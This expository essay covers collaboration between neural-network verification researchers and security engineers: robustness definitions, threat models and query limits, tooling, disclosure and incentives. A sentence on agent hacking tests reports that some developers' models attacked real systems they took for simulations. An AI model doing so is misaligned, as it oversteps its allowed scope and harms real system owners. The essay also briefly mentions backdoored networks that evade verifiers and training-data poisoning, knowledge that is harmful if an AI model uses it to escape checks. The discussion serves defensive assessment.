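
The carmaker did not accept R4, because its search had missed most of the narrow planted faults. A verification researcher can work out what such a search establishes. A security engineer knows whether an attacker could realistically alter photographs on their way to the service, and what the attacker would gain. The carmaker needs both kinds of knowledge, but the people who have them often work separately.

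There is little direct evidence on why verification researchers and security practitioners struggle to work together, because each available study covers only one of the two groups or a related problem. Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about why companies do not defend their models against attacks (*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, 2023). Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners about the access that outsiders have to their models and data (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). Neither study focuses on verification.

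Two other studies concern ordinary software. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) analyses 29 of 30 interviews with people who prove that code meets a formal specification. *Bridging the Gap* (Wan, Saxe and colleagues, 2024) draws on conversations with ten security practitioners about AI tools that look for flaws in software, and on the experience of its lead authors, who work at Meta. Both studies apply to the verification of machine-learning models only by analogy.

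### What "robust" and "verified" mean

Eleven researchers who work on neural-network verification give a standard definition of robustness in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025). A network f is robust around an input x̂ if, for every input x,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ.

The double bars denote distance, and ε and δ are small constants. The definition requires that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output scores. A security engineer who hears that a sign reader is "robust" will probably assume instead that an attacker cannot make it return the wrong label.

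Neither meaning implies the other. Let δ be 0.05, and suppose the service scores a photograph 0.51 for "50" and 0.49 for "80". An attacker who swaps the two scores moves the output by a distance of about 0.03, which the definition allows, but the label changes to "80". If the scores instead go from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.60 and 0.40, the output moves by about 0.55, which violates the definition even though the label is still "50".

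"Verified" is just as ambiguous. Dongol and Raad (2024) list open problems in *Problem Book 2024* for VeTSS, a British research institute for verified software linked to the National Cyber Security Centre. They observe that verification means different things to different people and organisations. At one extreme, an engineer presses a button and a tool looks for common bugs. At the other, a specialist writes a complete specification and a machine-checked proof that the program meets it.

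Even tools of a similar kind can disagree. In *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase*, Li, Lam and colleagues (2026) tried several on a short program with known bugs, including possible reads and writes outside an array. Infer, ESBMC and IKOS are all supposed to detect these out-of-bounds errors, but Infer reported nothing, ESBMC gave one warning and IKOS gave 17. IKOS also missed a memory leak that a fourth tool caught. A buyer who learns only that a program "passed a formal tool" therefore knows very little about the program.

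The annual competition for neural-network verifiers, VNN-COMP, has largely solved this problem among its participants by having every team answer the same question about the same network in a shared format, VNN-LIB. But the format is hard for outsiders to read. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the one-line definition above becomes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for a set of small images, and the format has no formally defined meaning. A simpler approach for a mixed team is to drop the word "robust" from contracts and reports and write out the claim, as the carmaker did with R1 to R5.

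### From a mathematical property to an attacker's goal

A limit on pixel distance is easy to put into a formula, but an attacker has no reason to respect it. Malware classifiers, which label files as harmless or malicious, show how verification researchers and security practitioners can write a better property together. An attacker wants a malicious file to keep working and be labelled harmless. A small distance between files is the wrong measure here, because slightly changing every byte would usually break the program, while adding material the program never uses can change thousands of bytes without affecting its behaviour.

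A security engineer can supply this knowledge, and a verification researcher can turn it into a property: a file that the classifier calls malicious must keep that label whatever the attacker adds. No one could query every possible addition, but the classifier's design can make the property provable. Let xᵢ be 1 if the file contains element i and 0 if it does not, and let the classifier call a file malicious when

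w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t.

If no weight is negative, adding elements to a file can never lower the sum. One query that returns "malicious" therefore shows that the classifier will also flag every file an attacker could make by adding elements to that one. This is a grey-box argument because the verifier has to know the design. The restriction on weights will probably cause more false alarms, because the classifier can no longer count any element as evidence that a file is harmless.

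The security engineer is also needed to identify attacks that the property doesn't cover. An attacker might remove or rewrite elements instead of adding them, or might have a different goal. For example, Mink and colleagues cite attackers who corrupted the training of VirusTotal's malware detector so that it flagged harmless files, which this property does not prevent.

Verification tools can also report violations that no attacker could carry out. A white-box tool treats an input as a list of numbers, so a yes-or-no feature of a file becomes 1 or 0. To save time, people often let the tool search every value in between, and it may then return a counterexample in which the feature equals 0.97, a value no real file has. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the "embedding gap". A security engineer who receives a few such counterexamples may stop reading the reports. Some of these researchers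 have developed Vehicle, a specification language in which the user states how real objects correspond to numbers. An easier precaution is to turn each counterexample back into a file and run it through the actual classifier before reporting it.

### Threat models that assume too much or too little

Grosse and colleagues compared the assumptions in published attacks with what practitioners reported in mid-2023. Each of the six kinds of attack they examined was possible against some respondents' systems, but the published versions often assumed more access than outsiders had. For evasion attacks, which alter an input to get a wrong output, they compared the number of queries each published black-box attack needs with the number practitioners' systems allow.

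| Queries allowed or needed | Share of respondents whose systems allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0 |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | 0 |
| No answer | 19.1% | |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers assume impractical numbers of queries, since most of the attacks need a number in a range where few systems set their limit. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows 5,000 or has no limit. About 24% of respondents allow more than 1,000 queries, which is over half of those who allow any.

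The criticism is stronger for other kinds of access. Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders the access needed for a white-box evasion attack, while 34.6% gave the access needed for a black-box one. Of 16 published attacks that corrupt training data, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of it, but at most about 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources. The figures are self-reported, and the survey excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so the results are weak evidence about today's language-model services.

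Query limits restrict verifiers too. Testing R3 requires at least 2,995 photographs, so a verifier with the same access as any outsider could test it on at most about 24% of these systems. A verifier may therefore have to ask for a higher limit than the attacker gets.

Practitioners can make the opposite mistake and underestimate how much access attackers have. One practitioner whom Mink and colleagues interviewed believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's systems to use altered inputs, although the company offered its models through a public interface that accepted inputs from outside. Another, who worked in banking, relied on the security team as the first line of defence, but ordinary security measures do not stop a customer from extracting private data through permitted queries.

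The two groups can correct each other if they write the threat model together before testing. The security engineer lists who can send inputs, what they see in return and how many queries they can make. The researcher then tests at that query limit and well above it, because a supplier can change the limit in minutes. Grosse and colleagues advise against security assessments that depend on such settings.

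### Nobody's job

Mink and colleagues recruited their 21 interviewees through Upwork, a website for freelancers, without mentioning security in the advertisement. The interviews lasted 80 minutes on average. Nearly half of the participants had never heard of attacks designed for machine-learning models, and only one had put a defence in place. Only one had tested a model for vulnerability to such attacks before release, and none monitored a model in use for them. Because the sample was small and deliberately varied, the study identifies barriers but does not measure how common they are across the industry.

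Several participants saw machine learning and security as separate fields. When the interviewers asked who should protect the model, participants named the security programmer, the web developers, the IT staff and the owner of the company. One participant had never worked on a project with the security team and said the two groups lived in different worlds. Teams that collected data and teams that trained models also knew little about each other's work, which makes it hard to trace an attack that begins in the data and takes effect in the finished model.

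The exception was a defence contractor who regularly dealt with attacks and had colleagues who were experts in both security and machine learning. The contractor's team added requirements about attacks even when clients had not asked for them, and had to persuade its data suppliers that the threat was real. The contractor estimated that a company would need three or four such experts, at a total cost of millions of dollars a year.

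Few companies can afford that. Mink and colleagues recommend appointing people within machine-learning teams to promote security, and many participants wanted defences built into the software libraries and cloud services they already used. Contract requirements may work faster. Several participants had taken security courses only because a client or regulator required it, so a supplier is more likely to make someone responsible for R4 if the carmaker writes R4 into the contract.

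People who test AI models in turn need security engineers to build the tests. A hacking test for an AI agent is a computer network, and a mistake in its set-up can change the result or cause real damage. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network had such a mistake, and other developers' models have attacked real systems that they treated as simulations.

A confidence interval would not reveal either problem. Before the first run, a security engineer would try to reach the internet from inside the test network, remove any working passwords and check what each account can do. During the runs, someone should watch the outgoing traffic and have the authority to stop the test.

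### Tools and proofs that are hard to use

The 30 people Brugger and colleagues interviewed had good reason to favor verification. Of these, 21 worked in universities or the public sector and 17 helped develop tools they used, although 27 of the interviews covered industrial projects. Even so, 19 of the 29 people included in the analysis said that verification takes a lot of expertise, and 15 found it hard to communicate with people outside the field. One said they could either ask for trust or lay out every issue.

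Twelve raised the problem of maintaining proofs. When engineers change a program, they may have to repair its proof by hand, and a small change to one definition can break proofs elsewhere. This applies only partly to neural networks. Retraining can change every weight and invalidate an earlier proof, but engineers can use a tool such as α,β-CROWN to attempt a new one automatically, which mainly takes computing time.

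Engineers at BAE Systems, a defence company, told Li and colleagues about similar problems when the researchers were looking for tools to check the company's electronic-warfare software. The engineers did not want to learn a new language for annotating code. One tool needed seven lines of annotation to verify a five-line loop. Automatic tools needed no annotations but together produced over 160,000 warnings, about 40,000 of them in library code that the program used. An engineer who spent one minute on each warning would need more than a year to read them all. Li and colleagues also left academic papers out of their search for tools because few linked to the software and many of those links were dead.

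A security engineer would also worry that many neural-network verifiers reason about a converted copy of the network and assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed program rounds its numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues cite researchers who built networks with backdoors that no verifier can detect if it ignores rounding. Black-box testing avoids this mismatch because every query runs the deployed program.

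Collaborations are likely to disappoint when researchers offer a prototype and practitioners expect a finished product. Dongol and Raad propose a scale of nine readiness levels that could make clear at the start of a project how close the work is to a finished product.

| Levels | Phase | What each level involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Foundational research | 1: principles of proof. 2: frameworks and ways to combine proofs. 3: experiments on small examples |
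| 4 to 6 | Translational development | 4: machine-checked verification of more small examples. 5: isolated examples of industrial strength, in laboratory conditions. 6: automated and reproducible work on several large cases |
| 7 to 9 | Industrial deployment | 7: integration with existing tools. 8: verification of systems in operation. 9: proofs that engineers maintain as the deployed system changes |

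On this scale, a competition proof about the collision-avoidance network ACAS Xu probably belongs at level 5. A security engineer who wants a new guarantee after every update is asking for level 9.

Some tools have reached everyday use by offering weaker guarantees. Dongol and Raad point to Infer, which Meta developed and Amazon's cloud business also uses. Developers need little training to use it, but it looks mostly for errors in how a program handles memory. Full proofs have also succeeded where the code is critical and rarely changes, as with the operating-system kernel seL4.

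The interviewees advised concentrating proofs on the most critical parts, and 13 of the 29 combined verification with testing or other checks, or recommended doing so. The carmaker could follow this advice by asking for a proof of the ordinary software that compares each reading with a digital map, and testing the classifier by sampling. When a proof fails, a concrete counterexample is usually the easiest result to explain to someone outside the field.

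### Data, secrecy and disclosure

According to Wan and colleagues, large companies have records of real security flaws, including how analysts found them and why they mattered, but keep them private. Researchers therefore mostly work with public or artificial examples. Wan and colleagues cite studies in which up to 70% of the flaw labels from public code were wrong, and in which tools trained on artificial examples lost more than half their performance on realistic code.

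Companies have good reasons to keep these records secret, since an attacker could use them. Wan and colleagues suggest removing identifying details before sharing data, but nobody has a reliable way to do this while keeping the patterns that make the data useful. If sharing is still too risky, researchers could work inside the company or in a simulated copy of its systems, much like the secure access others propose for outside evaluators of AI models.

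A verifier faces the same conflict over publishing results. An altered photograph that makes the service read 50 as 80 proves a violation but is also a working attack on every car that uses the service. Some employers also control what their staff may publish. The paper from BAE Systems, for example, carries a public-release approval from December 2025 and a note that export controls do not apply.

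Before testing starts, the parties should agree on how to disclose violations. Their agreement can state who hears of a violation first, how long the supplier has to fix it and what the researcher may publish afterwards. The researcher might publish the method and the number of violations immediately, but the photographs that caused them only after the fix. Other researchers cannot reproduce the violations until then, so the agreement should let an approval authority reproduce them privately.

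### What each side gets rewarded for

Researchers advance by publishing, and a method that beats earlier ones on a standard dataset is easier to publish than one that fits a particular company. But Wan and colleagues found that security teams prefer a tool that is extremely good at finding one serious kind of flaw, even if it misses all the others, because different teams handle different flaws. Security teams also need to adapt the tool to their own code, which is hard if the researchers never release it. A study cited by Wan and colleagues found that only 25.5% of 55 papers on finding flaws with deep learning came with a public tool, and 27.3% of the available tools did not work.

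Standard datasets can also make a tool look more useful than it is. In some, half the code samples contain a flaw. On such a dataset, if a tool catches 90% of flawed samples and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, nine out of ten of its warnings are correct. If only one sample in 100 has a flaw, as might be the case in a real product, the same tool correctly flags 90 of every 10,000 samples and wrongly flags 990. The security team would have to read 11 false alarms for each real flaw the tool catches, and Wan and colleagues say companies are unlikely to adopt a tool with about that many.

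Companies reward features and accuracy. One participant in the study by Mink and colleagues said that a bank would not accept a defence that lowered a model's accuracy, because errors cost it money. This would rule out randomized smoothing for many buyers, because taking a majority vote over noisy copies of an input usually lowers accuracy. Other participants had no time to develop defences.

Verification is particularly hard to justify on business grounds. In the interviews by Brugger and colleagues, 12 of 29 participants described finding bugs as a success. A proof that finds no bugs is better news for users, but a manager may see only the cost. Dongol and Raad therefore want surveys that ask companies what they pay for verification now, how much they would pay, and why it benefits a business "even when nothing breaks". They pose these as open questions, along with how much code anyone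 verifies each day.

Conference organisers could provide some remedies. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the practical work they ask for takes extra effort and may earn little credit from reviewers. They hope that badges for working software will change this, and they also want papers about practical experience, sessions for industry and internships. They ask companies to publish benchmarks that reflect their own needs, so that researchers can publish results that security teams can use.

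### Why protocol verification worked

Verification and security expertise already combine well in work on security protocols. Pellen and colleagues' black-box checking loop found every known violation in the SSH, DTLS and Bluetooth systems they studied, though they ran it on previously learned state machines instead of live devices.

Several conditions made this possible. A protocol usually has a public standard that defines its messages and their order, so both groups can start from the same document. It also has requirements whose security meaning is obvious. For example, a server must not grant access before checking the user's identity. Anyone can install an open-source SSH server and query it as often as they like, without needing the supplier's permission or private data.

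The work also divides naturally. A protocol expert writes the adapter for the protocol's messages, and a verification expert builds the learner and the model checker. Together they produce a short sequence of messages that a security engineer can replay and recognise as an attack. However, Dongol and Raad describe a "chasm" between theoretical protocol models and real code, and ask how to reduce the expertise the tools require.

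The sign-reading service lacks most of these advantages. No public standard lists the alterations an attacker might make to a photograph, and the supplier controls how many queries anyone can send. But the carmaker can divide the work on R4 the same way. Its security engineer decides which alterations are realistic and plants the faults, and the researcher designs the search.
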